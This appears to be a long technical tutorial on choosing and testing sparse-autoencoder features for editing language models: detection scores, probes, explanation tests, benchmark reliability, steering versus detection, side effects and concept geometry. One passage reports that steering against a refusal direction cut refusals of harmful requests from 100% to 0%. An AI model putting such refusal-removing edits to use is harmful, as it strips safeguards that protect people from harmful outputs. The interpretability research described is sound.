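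The source of the text matters too. If all the bird inputs come from an encyclopedia and the rest come from web forums, a feature for encyclopedic style will look like a bird feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found what may be an example of this in Gemma-2-9B. When they looked for the features that best separated sentences containing "living room" from other sentences, the top eight included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments.

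Pairs of images that differ in one attribute can show whether a feature responds to that attribute or to something that usually occurs with it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made synthetic pairs of this kind, for example by changing a bird's belly from solid to striped, and checked whether the features matched to "striped belly" switched on in the changed image. In SAEs for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries tended to agree better with the labels but do worse on the pairs. Some of the better agreement therefore probably came from attributes that occurred alongside the labelled one.

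### Comparing a feature with a probe

A linear probe trained on the full activations shows how far a feature's F1 score could rise above 0.83. If the probe reaches 0.95 on the same held-out inputs, the feature's score is about 87% of the probe's. If the probe also reaches only 0.83, a different feature probably won't help. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) similarly uses a normalised F1 score to measure how much of a class's linearly readable information a single feature captures.

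A k-sparse probe shows whether more features would close the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues chose its features by the difference in average activation,

dᵢ = |average of zᵢ on members − average of zᵢ on non-members|

and kept the k features with the largest values. Plotting the probe's score against k gives a curve. If the curve is flat from the start and close to the full probe's score, one feature is enough. A jump at the second feature followed by a flat stretch suggests a split in two, as with upper- and lowercase L. A slow climb suggests that the SAE spreads the category over many features, and if the curve never reaches the full probe's score, the chosen features may lack some of the information.

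Across 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probe scores for Gemma-2-9B rose with k, the number of SAE features in the probe. But probes with up to 128 features had no overall advantage over ordinary methods. With plenty of balanced training data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them to the other methods slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on the full activations when the researchers changed the language of the test text or the names in it.

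A k-sparse probe can overstate how well a feature matches a category. Chanin points out that the probe learns its own threshold, so a feature's score does not drop when it fires weakly on many inputs outside the category. An edit that acts wherever the feature is active would still affect those inputs.

Klotz and colleagues avoid this by counting any activation above zero as firing. Their method finds the feature that best matches the category, sets aside the category members that feature fires on, and looks for another feature that best matches the remaining members. It stops when F1 no longer improves. Suppose, in the bird example, a penguin feature fires on 90 of the 100 missed inputs and on five non-bird inputs that the first feature didn't fire on. Together, the two features have 490 correct activations and 65 wrong ones, and F1 rises from 0.83 to 0.93.

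A larger dictionary offers more candidates, which raises the best score even if the features are meaningless. Klotz and colleagues therefore apply the same search to an SAE with random weights and subtract its score.

The feature that covers the rest of a category may also have a decoder direction similar to the first feature's. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together, for an IoU of 7/366, or about 0.02. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. In a wider sample of pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features fired at largely separate positions in about a fifth of the pairs. An editor looking for the rest of a category can therefore start with features whose decoder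 directions are close to the first feature's.

### How many features share a category

Yang and colleagues measure how widely a category is spread without training a probe. Let A(c,k) be the average activation of feature k on inputs from category c. Dividing by the total over all features gives each feature's share:

B(c,k) = A(c,k) / [A(c,1) + A(c,2) + … + A(c,m)]

The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and top-1 concentration is the largest share:

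EffFeat(c) = exp(−Σₖ B(c,k) log B(c,k))

Top1C(c) = maxₖ B(c,k)

If four features have equal shares, the effective number is 4 and the top-1 concentration is 0.25. If one feature has 80% and two others have 10% each, the effective number is about 1.9 and the top-1 concentration is 0.8.

In GPT-2, an ordinary SAE spread each of the six relations over an effective number of hundreds to thousands of features, with a top-1 concentration near zero. For the SAE with reserved units, the effective number was close to 1. However, the published formula for that SAE covers only the six reserved units, which would cap the effective number at 6. This difference in definition may explain part of the gap.

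These measures also count features that have nothing to do with the category. A sentence about birds activates features for English, punctuation and anything else it contains, and all of them count towards "birds". The Llama feature that is active on 96.67% of tokens would add to the total for every category. An ordinary SAE could therefore have a perfect bird feature and still get a high effective number. Using the difference dᵢ instead of the average activation would remove most of this effect, because dᵢ is close to zero for features that are equally active on members and non-members.

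### Why the strongest examples overstate the match

Public collections usually show the texts on which a feature fires most strongly. In the worked example, the top 20 could all be about birds, since the 60 wrong activations may all be weak. The 100 missed inputs can't appear in such a list. People who judge only these examples can estimate precision among the strongest activations, but not recall. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires only on pets. Every strong example fits the description "animal", so "animal" scores as well as "pet", even though the neuron misses bears, monkeys and flamingos.

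Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often features fail to activate on text that resembles the examples that activate them. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, without a label for the feature, and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with convincing labels (a label score of at least 0.9), 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. To check that the new texts were fair tests, human judges compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with real examples of that feature. The judges rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave 83% of real examples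 the same rating when judging them in the same way.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent some of the problems of large dictionaries. These figures may be too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired rarely or stopped firing on shortened examples. The exclusions removed 79% of the sample for SAEs with a million features.

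High sensitivity doesn't guarantee high recall. If a feature's activating examples are all about songbirds, the new texts will be too, and the feature can score 1.0 for sensitivity even if it misses every penguin. To measure recall, an editor still needs examples chosen from the category itself, not from the feature's activations.

### Tests of written explanations

Many editors rely on a feature's written explanation instead of collecting examples. In 2023, OpenAI researchers published GPT-4's explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, each with a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8.

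On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the phrases it fired on fitted the explanation. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. An editor who starts with a category would swap the two names. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. The mean F1 score was 0.56, and across these 300 explanations F1 did not rise with the original score (correlation −0.1).

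Huang and colleagues show how a poor explanation could score so well. The original test used five texts with very strong activations and five random ones. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The test reveals the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If it appears in a share n of all texts, the probability is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

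which is about 0.5% when one text in a thousand mentions 2001. Oikarinen and colleagues later confirmed the weakness of this sampling method. With randomly chosen texts, adding wrong labels lowered the correlation score for over 99% of units. With half the texts taken from the strongest activations, it did so for only 60%.

More recent work finds similar errors in explanations of SAE features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, explained as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that explanation did not activate the feature at all, but code in the programming language Dart did. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were selected to illustrate the advantages of the paper's own method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

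Zhang and Wang applied a stricter test to over 600 SAEs. A language model reads an explanation of a feature and three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activation, then ranks the texts by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The rankings were right 64.1% of the time for most features, but 61.8% for the quarter that contributed most to the total activation. The difference is small and did not appear in every type of SAE, but an editor is likely to choose features from that quarter because they contribute so much.

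They also compared tests on 80 artificial features. For each feature, they paired the correct explanation with one that swapped the inputs causing medium and high activation. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher all 80 times. Tests based only on whether a feature fired did so at most 22 times, because both explanations predicted firing on the same inputs.

An editor can build a better test from ordinary text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one language model to explain each feature from its strongest examples and others from every quarter of its activation range, and a second model to test the explanation on separate articles. Some of the test texts don't activate the feature but do activate another with a similar direction. For a bird feature, these might be texts about bats or aeroplanes, which are harder to tell apart from texts about birds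 than random text is.

### Which benchmark scores to trust

Before choosing a feature, an editor has to choose an SAE, and published comparisons often rely on SAEBench. Chanin's audit, which found two of its scores unreliable, covered six scores in all and tested them in three ways:

- **Repetition.** Chanin ran each score five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds. Any variation is noise.
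- **Training.** He scored SAEs at many stages of training. A good score should generally rise, and should separate different SAEs by more than it fluctuates.
- **Known features.** He scored 35 SAEs trained on artificial data and checked whether those that had recovered the true features better got higher scores.

The two scores that failed both involve ablation. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male. The score is how much of the bias disappears after ablating the features most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for other professions.

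For each score, the table gives the smallest difference between two Gemma-2-2B SAEs that a single run can reliably detect. It also gives the score's correlation with SAE quality in equivalent tests on artificial data, where quality means how closely an SAE's feature directions match the true ones.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, one feature | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
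| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 features ablated | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 0.016 | Not testable |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.004 | Not testable |

RAVEL measures whether features can change one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing others. Both RAVEL and the explanation score depend on real language, so neither works on artificial data.

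SCR looks acceptable when it ablates ten features, but even then it scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP's correlation with quality was −0.03 with ten features and 0.60 with 500. The correlation was even higher (0.71) when Chanin tested TPP on features that the SAEs had no room to learn, so TPP seems to measure something other than how well an SAE has learned its features.

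The most reliable score was a version of k-sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five. With one feature, a single run of this version can reliably detect a difference of 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the original. The larger version clearly separated SAEs of very different designs, but separated similar ones less reliably. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three training runs of each, only seven of 34 measurements detected a difference between variants that was unlikely to be chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were k-sparse probing on the 113 datasets with one feature and with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

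K-sparse probing also becomes less informative as k grows. When probes used 16 features, accuracy on single artificial features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An editor comparing SAEs should look at results for probes that use one or a few features and ignore small differences. All the training comparisons used Gemma-2-2B, so the scores might separate SAEs better or worse on other models.

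Chanin also cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing. A high score may therefore have little to do with what an SAE has learned. To check this for a particular category, an editor can find the best-matching feature in an untrained SAE of the same size and compare its held-out F1 with that of the chosen feature.

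## Testing the match by changing the feature

A feature can detect a category almost perfectly and still have little effect when an editor strengthens it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which one direction in the activations separated names of invented things from names of real ones without error from layer 5 onwards. Steering along that direction barely changed the model's behaviour, except to make it fabricate slightly more. Steering along a refusal direction made the model decline to answer, although that direction was a weak detector of invented names. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.20. Rotating the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test.

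### Why a good detector can be a poor handle

Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose one number in an activation is the strength of the category plus the length of the sentence, and another is the length alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing a sentence to fit the category while keeping its length changes only the first number, so the direction from non-members to members is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would strengthen the category but also lower the number for length.

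Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of members and non-members, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as a good detector does. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction approaches that of μ₁ − μ₀.

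Sadeghi and Becker set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Pushing harder along a direction changes the model's behaviour more overall, so a comparison at equal strength could have favoured directions that merely disrupt the model. They tested truthful answers and positive reviews in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

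The best detectors had an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference. The best steering directions always lay closer to the plain difference. At ten depths in each model, the best detector and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 cases. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21–64% of the plain difference's effect. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the plain difference, and a direction between the two did 27–56% better. That advantage shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models when the researchers computed the directions from the same kind of text that they steered. How much an editor loses by steering with a detector therefore depends on the category.

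The effect of a direction also depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. For a small push along a direction v, they write the change in that probability as a product of three factors:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the resulting change in the model's scores for every possible next token, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability.

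The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output. Few directions change it much. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the sensitivity of the output was concentrated in the equivalent of 23–47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. A detector can rely on a direction outside this group.

The second factor, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.1 when q is 1%. A "coffee" direction will therefore have little immediate effect mid-sentence where no word about coffee would fit. While steered text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

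Alignment, the third factor, is how much the push favours the concept's words over others, and it can change from one word to the next. Shafran and Geva gave a model a short text in which box A is blue and box B is green. The text ended with a question about A's colour, and they steered the model towards "green". The output was over three times as sensitive to changes at the last word as at earlier ones. But alignment was only 0.14 at the last word, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", so steering at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of steering at the last word.

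They then compared high and low values of each factor across 16,000 texts and 50 concepts. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while with low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely. They also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Median steering scores rose by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned evidently helped with detection but not with steering. The method works better for categories with a typical vocabulary, such as places, than for deception, which lacks one.

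### Input features and output features

SAE features show the same division. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. To tell the two kinds apart, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, then list the feature's 20 highest-scoring tokens.

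The input score is the share of the tokens most strongly activating the feature that appear on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that then ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

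The score is close to 1 if steering makes a listed token almost certain, and close to 0 if no listed token becomes likely.

One layer-8 feature in a Gemma 2 model, whose list consists of variants of "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature, whose list consists of variants of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

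Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were typically high and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. A few features scored high on both, but these often promoted words that go with the feature's main word instead of the main word. For instance, strengthening a "contact" feature in Gemma-2-2B produced "lenses".

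Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Among features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1–1.4. Selecting the same number of features at random brought no improvement. Selecting by output score also helped when the researchers considered only late layers.

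On AxBench, the researchers kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average score for Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, gains of 86% and 21% over their own unfiltered runs. The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement relative to AxBench's original results for SAEs. AxBench pairs each feature with one concept, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average. An editor who has already chosen a category can't drop it and has to look for another feature.

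A high output score also doesn't show that a feature matches the editor's category, because the score uses the feature's own list of tokens. The editor still has to check that the listed tokens belong to the category.

When an edit uses many features, choosing them only by how well they distinguish members of the category from non-members can leave out useful ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked the features of Gemma-2-2B by several such measures. They kept the top 50 and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these mixed sets steered the model better than the top 100 features did. They suggest that feature splitting is partly responsible, since a feature that covers only part of a split category can rank low as a detector and still steer well. Adding features with directions similar to those of the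 top-ranked ones improved success rates in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, though mostly by less than two percentage points.

### A feature that read a setting without controlling it

A case study posted on a forum in August 2026 shows how an editor can mistake a feature that tracks the input for one that controls behaviour. The result is preliminary, comes from one author, and is based mostly on a single fine-tuned model. The author trained Gemma 4 E4B on conversations in which the system prompt rated each of five personality traits between 0 and 1, such as 0.90 for neuroticism, and the replies expressed that personality. Some SAE features then tracked the neuroticism rating with correlations of around 0.9, but strengthening them produced little or no reliable change in behaviour.

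The author also computed a direction from prompts that contrasted anxious language with calm language, and steering along it changed the neuroticism of the replies. The number-tracking features had a median rank of 7,695 by similarity to this direction, and none was in the top 32. Features that distinguished anxious from calm language had a median rank of 70, and 11 were in the top 32. A direction rebuilt from only 32 SAE features still changed the model's personality, so the dictionary contained features that could steer that personality.

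The number-tracking features were probably detecting the number itself, much as the "coff" feature in Llama 3.1 8B detected letters. But across 90 replies, the number in the prompt had almost no correlation with the neuroticism the model expressed (−0.015). The fine-tuning may have failed to connect the number to the behaviour, in which case no feature that tracked the number could have controlled the behaviour. A model that reliably followed the numbers would be a better test.

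The author found a similar separation for formality in Gemma 2 2B, but the steering results there were weak, and one test failed. For refusal, however, the features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with those that made up the steering direction, sharing 13 of the top 32. Steering against refusal reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and steering towards it raised the rate on harmless requests from 0% to 90%. The author guesses that a harmful request affects refusal fairly directly, while a personality number has to pass through several intermediate steps. Features that detect a category well can therefore also control it in some cases, but only a steering test can show which ones.

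### Interpretability scores and steering

If detecting and steering often involve different features, a dictionary with accurate labels may not be good for editing. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs of 16,000 features each, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B.

Each SAE received two scores, one for interpretability and one for steering. The interpretability score is the accuracy of automatic feature descriptions on new texts. For the steering score, 100 features per SAE were strengthened, and a language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the described concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings.

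The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16–0.42), so the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54). Among SAEs with about 160 or more, τ was not clearly different from zero.

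Some of this relationship may come from the method. The steering score depends on whether the text contains the concept in the feature's description, so a wrong description can lower both scores.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much strengthening each one changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next token:

ΔC = −log p(likeliest token with steering) + log p(likeliest token without steering)

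If the highest probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, ΔC is log 2, or about 0.69. Large changes in either direction counted. The measure ignores which tokens become more likely, so it finds features that strongly affect the output, whatever their meaning. It still selected better features for steering than the output score did:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
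| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which may have inflated the scores in the last row. Even so, all the averages are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. (Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported −0.069 in an earlier version of the paper, but that figure is for the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score.) The result doesn't mean that interpretability makes steering worse, and because it compares whole SAEs, it can't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better than the others. For an editor choosing an SAE, an interpretability score is a weak guide to steering,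 and perhaps no guide once the editor has tested features for their effect on the output.

### Whether an edit changes other categories

An edit that changes its target may also change many other things. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this with sentences generated from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's categories exactly. They used 382,884 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

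The researchers trained several types of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They also varied how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training text, to see whether the SAEs would fail to separate the two.

Their first measure was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = average over categories j of corr(fⱼ, zⱼ)

Here zⱼ indicates whether a sentence belongs to category j, and fⱼ is the activation of the feature that correlated most with zⱼ on the training sentences. The correlation in the formula is calculated on the test sentences, where all the categories are independent. Single SAE features scored well below supervised probes. Most methods, including probes, got worse once the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training text exceeded 0.5.

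Four further scores helped to explain the gap. The first two start from a table of how important each feature i is for predicting each category j:

disentanglement of feature i = 1 − H(importance of feature i across categories)

completeness of category j = 1 − H(importance across features for category j)

H is the entropy, scaled between 0 and 1. Disentanglement is 1 if a feature matters for only one category, and completeness is 1 if a category depends on only one feature. The third score, informativeness, is how accurately a probe can predict the categories from all the features together. Explicitness is high if a very simple probe is enough.

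Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for all the SAEs, but completeness was low. Most features therefore corresponded to one category, but each category was spread over many features. K-sparse probes kept improving noticeably until they used at least ten features, which is a lot for a distinction as simple as past versus present tense. With one type of SAE, they were still improving noticeably at 50.

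Most features corresponded to a single category, so Mueller and colleagues expected that steering one would change only that category. To test this, they looked for the feature that most influenced each category, measured by its effect on a probe in the model's last layer. They chose features by influence because the feature that best detects a category might not be the best one to steer. They then set each chosen feature to five times its highest training value and used last-layer probes to record the change in every category.

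Let E(i→j) be the absolute change in the log-probability of category j after steering the feature for category i. The two scores are

independence of i = E(i→i) / sum of E(j→i) over other categories j

selectivity of i = E(i→i) / sum of E(i→j) over other categories j

Independence is low if features for other categories also change category i, and selectivity is low if the feature for category i also changes other categories. The sums leave out alternatives of the same kind, such as positive and negative sentiment, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. The table gives the mean for each type of SAE, with the highest value for any category in brackets. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training text.

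| SAE type | Correlation | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.33 (0.76) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) |
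| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.21 (0.51) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) |

(Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between pairs of activations. The researchers trained them on the last layer instead of the middle one, so their scores are not fully comparable with the others.)

With a selectivity of 0.30, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. Changing the feature for positive sentiment can affect eight other categories (two voices, two tenses and four domains), so each would change by about 40% as much as sentiment on average. A few edits scored much higher, meaning their side effects were much smaller relative to the intended effect. Side effects were common even when the training text had almost no correlation between science and positive sentiment, so that correlation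 can't be the main cause.

Because the scores add up all the side effects, they would fall if the researchers tested more categories, and they are comparable only with scores from studies that tested a similar list of categories. Some of the apparent side effects could also be probe errors. On ordinary test sentences, each probe was accurate on its own category and at chance on the others, but setting a feature to five times its maximum may produce activations unlike any in the probes' training data.

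Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. If the features don't interact, the combined effect on a category should equal the sum of the separate effects:

Δ(both) = Δ(first feature) + Δ(second feature)

This prediction was almost exact, with an R² of 0.93–1.00. That is compatible with the low selectivity, because additivity makes side effects predictable but does not reduce them. For example, suppose that steering a science feature raises the score for science by 3 and the score for positive sentiment by 1, while steering a sentiment feature raises sentiment by 3 and science by 0.5. If the effects are additive, steering both features raises science by 3.5 and sentiment by 4, even though each edit changes both categories.

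The researchers interpret additivity as a sign that the features act on separate subspaces. It is weak evidence for that, because effects also add up for overlapping directions if the rest of the model responds roughly linearly. If a later part of the model reads sentiment by taking the inner product of the activation with a vector b, then steering along directions u and v changes the result by

⟨b, u + v⟩ = ⟨b, u⟩ + ⟨b, v⟩

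This holds for any u and v. The science edit leaves sentiment unchanged only if its direction is perpendicular to b, and checking for additivity doesn't show whether it is.

An editor could still correct for predictable side effects. In the example, an editor could strengthen the science feature fully and weaken the sentiment feature by a third of its tested strength. Science would then rise by about 2.8, and sentiment would stay the same. Mueller and colleagues did not test such corrections, which would work only for side effects the editor had measured. Their study covers four kinds of category, in sentences much more uniform than ordinary text.

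### Which tests to run first

Detection is the sensible first test because it takes little enough compute to run on a whole dictionary and shows which cases an ablation can affect. An editor who plans to steer should check precision and recall, but also look for features whose decoder directions promote the category's words. A search for features that fire on "hair" would have missed the "hair" feature, which had an input score of zero.

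The second test measures how changing a feature affects the target. The output score needs only one run of the model per feature, so the editor can use it to narrow the candidates to a few. The editor can then generate text with each remaining feature changed by several amounts, using the kinds of prompt the edit must handle, because a change that works in one context may fail in another.

To estimate how much of a change any steering would have caused, an editor can also steer the model in a random direction that has the same effect on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. The share of uncertain wrong answers that became admissions of ignorance rose by 44 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 30 in Qwen3.5-9B and 18 in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random directions.

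The editor measures effects on other categories last, because a feature that does nothing to its target would look harmless. This step takes more work, since it needs a probe or a set of labelled outputs for each category. Tests on neutral text can reveal general disruption but may miss a change in one category, while a selectivity score covers only the categories on the editor's list. That list should start with categories that often occur alongside the target or are close to it in meaning. For an edit that combines several features, the editor can predict the total effect by adding up the separate effects, but should check the prediction on the full combination, because Mueller and colleagues tested only pairs.

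## How models arrange categories and subcategories

An edit aimed at birds can also change the categories above and below them, such as animals and owls. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account in which the vector for a subcategory is the vector for its parent category plus a perpendicular part specific to the subcategory. The paper's evidence comes from a model's output embeddings, the vectors it uses to score each possible next token, but editors usually change earlier layers.

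### From next-token scores to category vectors

Let λ(x) be the activation in the final layer after a text x, and let γ(y) be the output embedding of token y. The probability of y as the next token is proportional to

exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Adding a vector v to the activation therefore changes the log-odds between two tokens by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was.

These probabilities do not determine the angles between the embeddings. If someone stretched all the embeddings along one direction and shrank the activations to match, every probability would stay the same. To choose among the possible coordinates, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a "causal inner product". It makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely, as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to can. In practice,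 they approximate it by whitening the embeddings:

g(y) = C^(−1/2)(γ(y) − μ)

ℓ(x) = C^(1/2)λ(x)

Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the whole vocabulary's embeddings. Whitening makes the embeddings vary equally in every direction without changing the model's probabilities.

Park and colleagues then require that adding a direction for "is an animal" make animal words more likely. Adding it must not affect concepts that vary independently of animals, or any distinction within the category, such as mammal versus bird.

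The last condition has a strong consequence. Since "dog" and "cat" are both animals, adding the animal direction a can't change the odds between them, so a·g(dog) must equal a·g(cat). The same holds for any two words that are not animals, such as "chair" and "cloud". With a suitable choice of origin,

a·g(y) = b for every animal word, and 0 for every other word

where b is a positive number. Multiplying the unit direction a by b gives the vector ℓ_animal, which has a definite length as well as a direction. If such vectors existed exactly for every category, "penguin" would be as much a bird as "robin", with no trace of the typicality that people report.

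### Why the parent is perpendicular to the difference

The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal has one inner product with every mammal word, another with every other animal word, and an inner product of zero with all remaining words. It therefore contrasts mammals with other animals. That distinction lies within the category "animal", so adding ℓ_animal must leave it unchanged. Under the causal inner product, this means that the two vectors are perpendicular:

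ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The same reasoning applies to differences between sibling categories. The vector from mammal to bird is perpendicular to ℓ_animal and to the vector from plant to animal.

In a simple example, ℓ_animal = (2, 0, 0), ℓ_mammal = (2, 1, 0) and ℓ_bird = (2, 0, 1). Each child contains the whole parent vector, and the differences (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular to it. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the animal part.

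The toy model of absorption has the same arrangement, where an SAE could learn either the child's own part c or the merged direction p + c. Park and colleagues point out that features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would be nearly parallel and hard to separate. They suggest that interpretability methods look for the differences between them instead.

A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, can be represented by the polytope whose corners are the four category vectors. If texts can produce every mix of probabilities for the alternatives, this polytope must be a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. Three vectors on one line would not be enough, because moving along the line could not make the third alternative more likely without also changing the odds between the first two.

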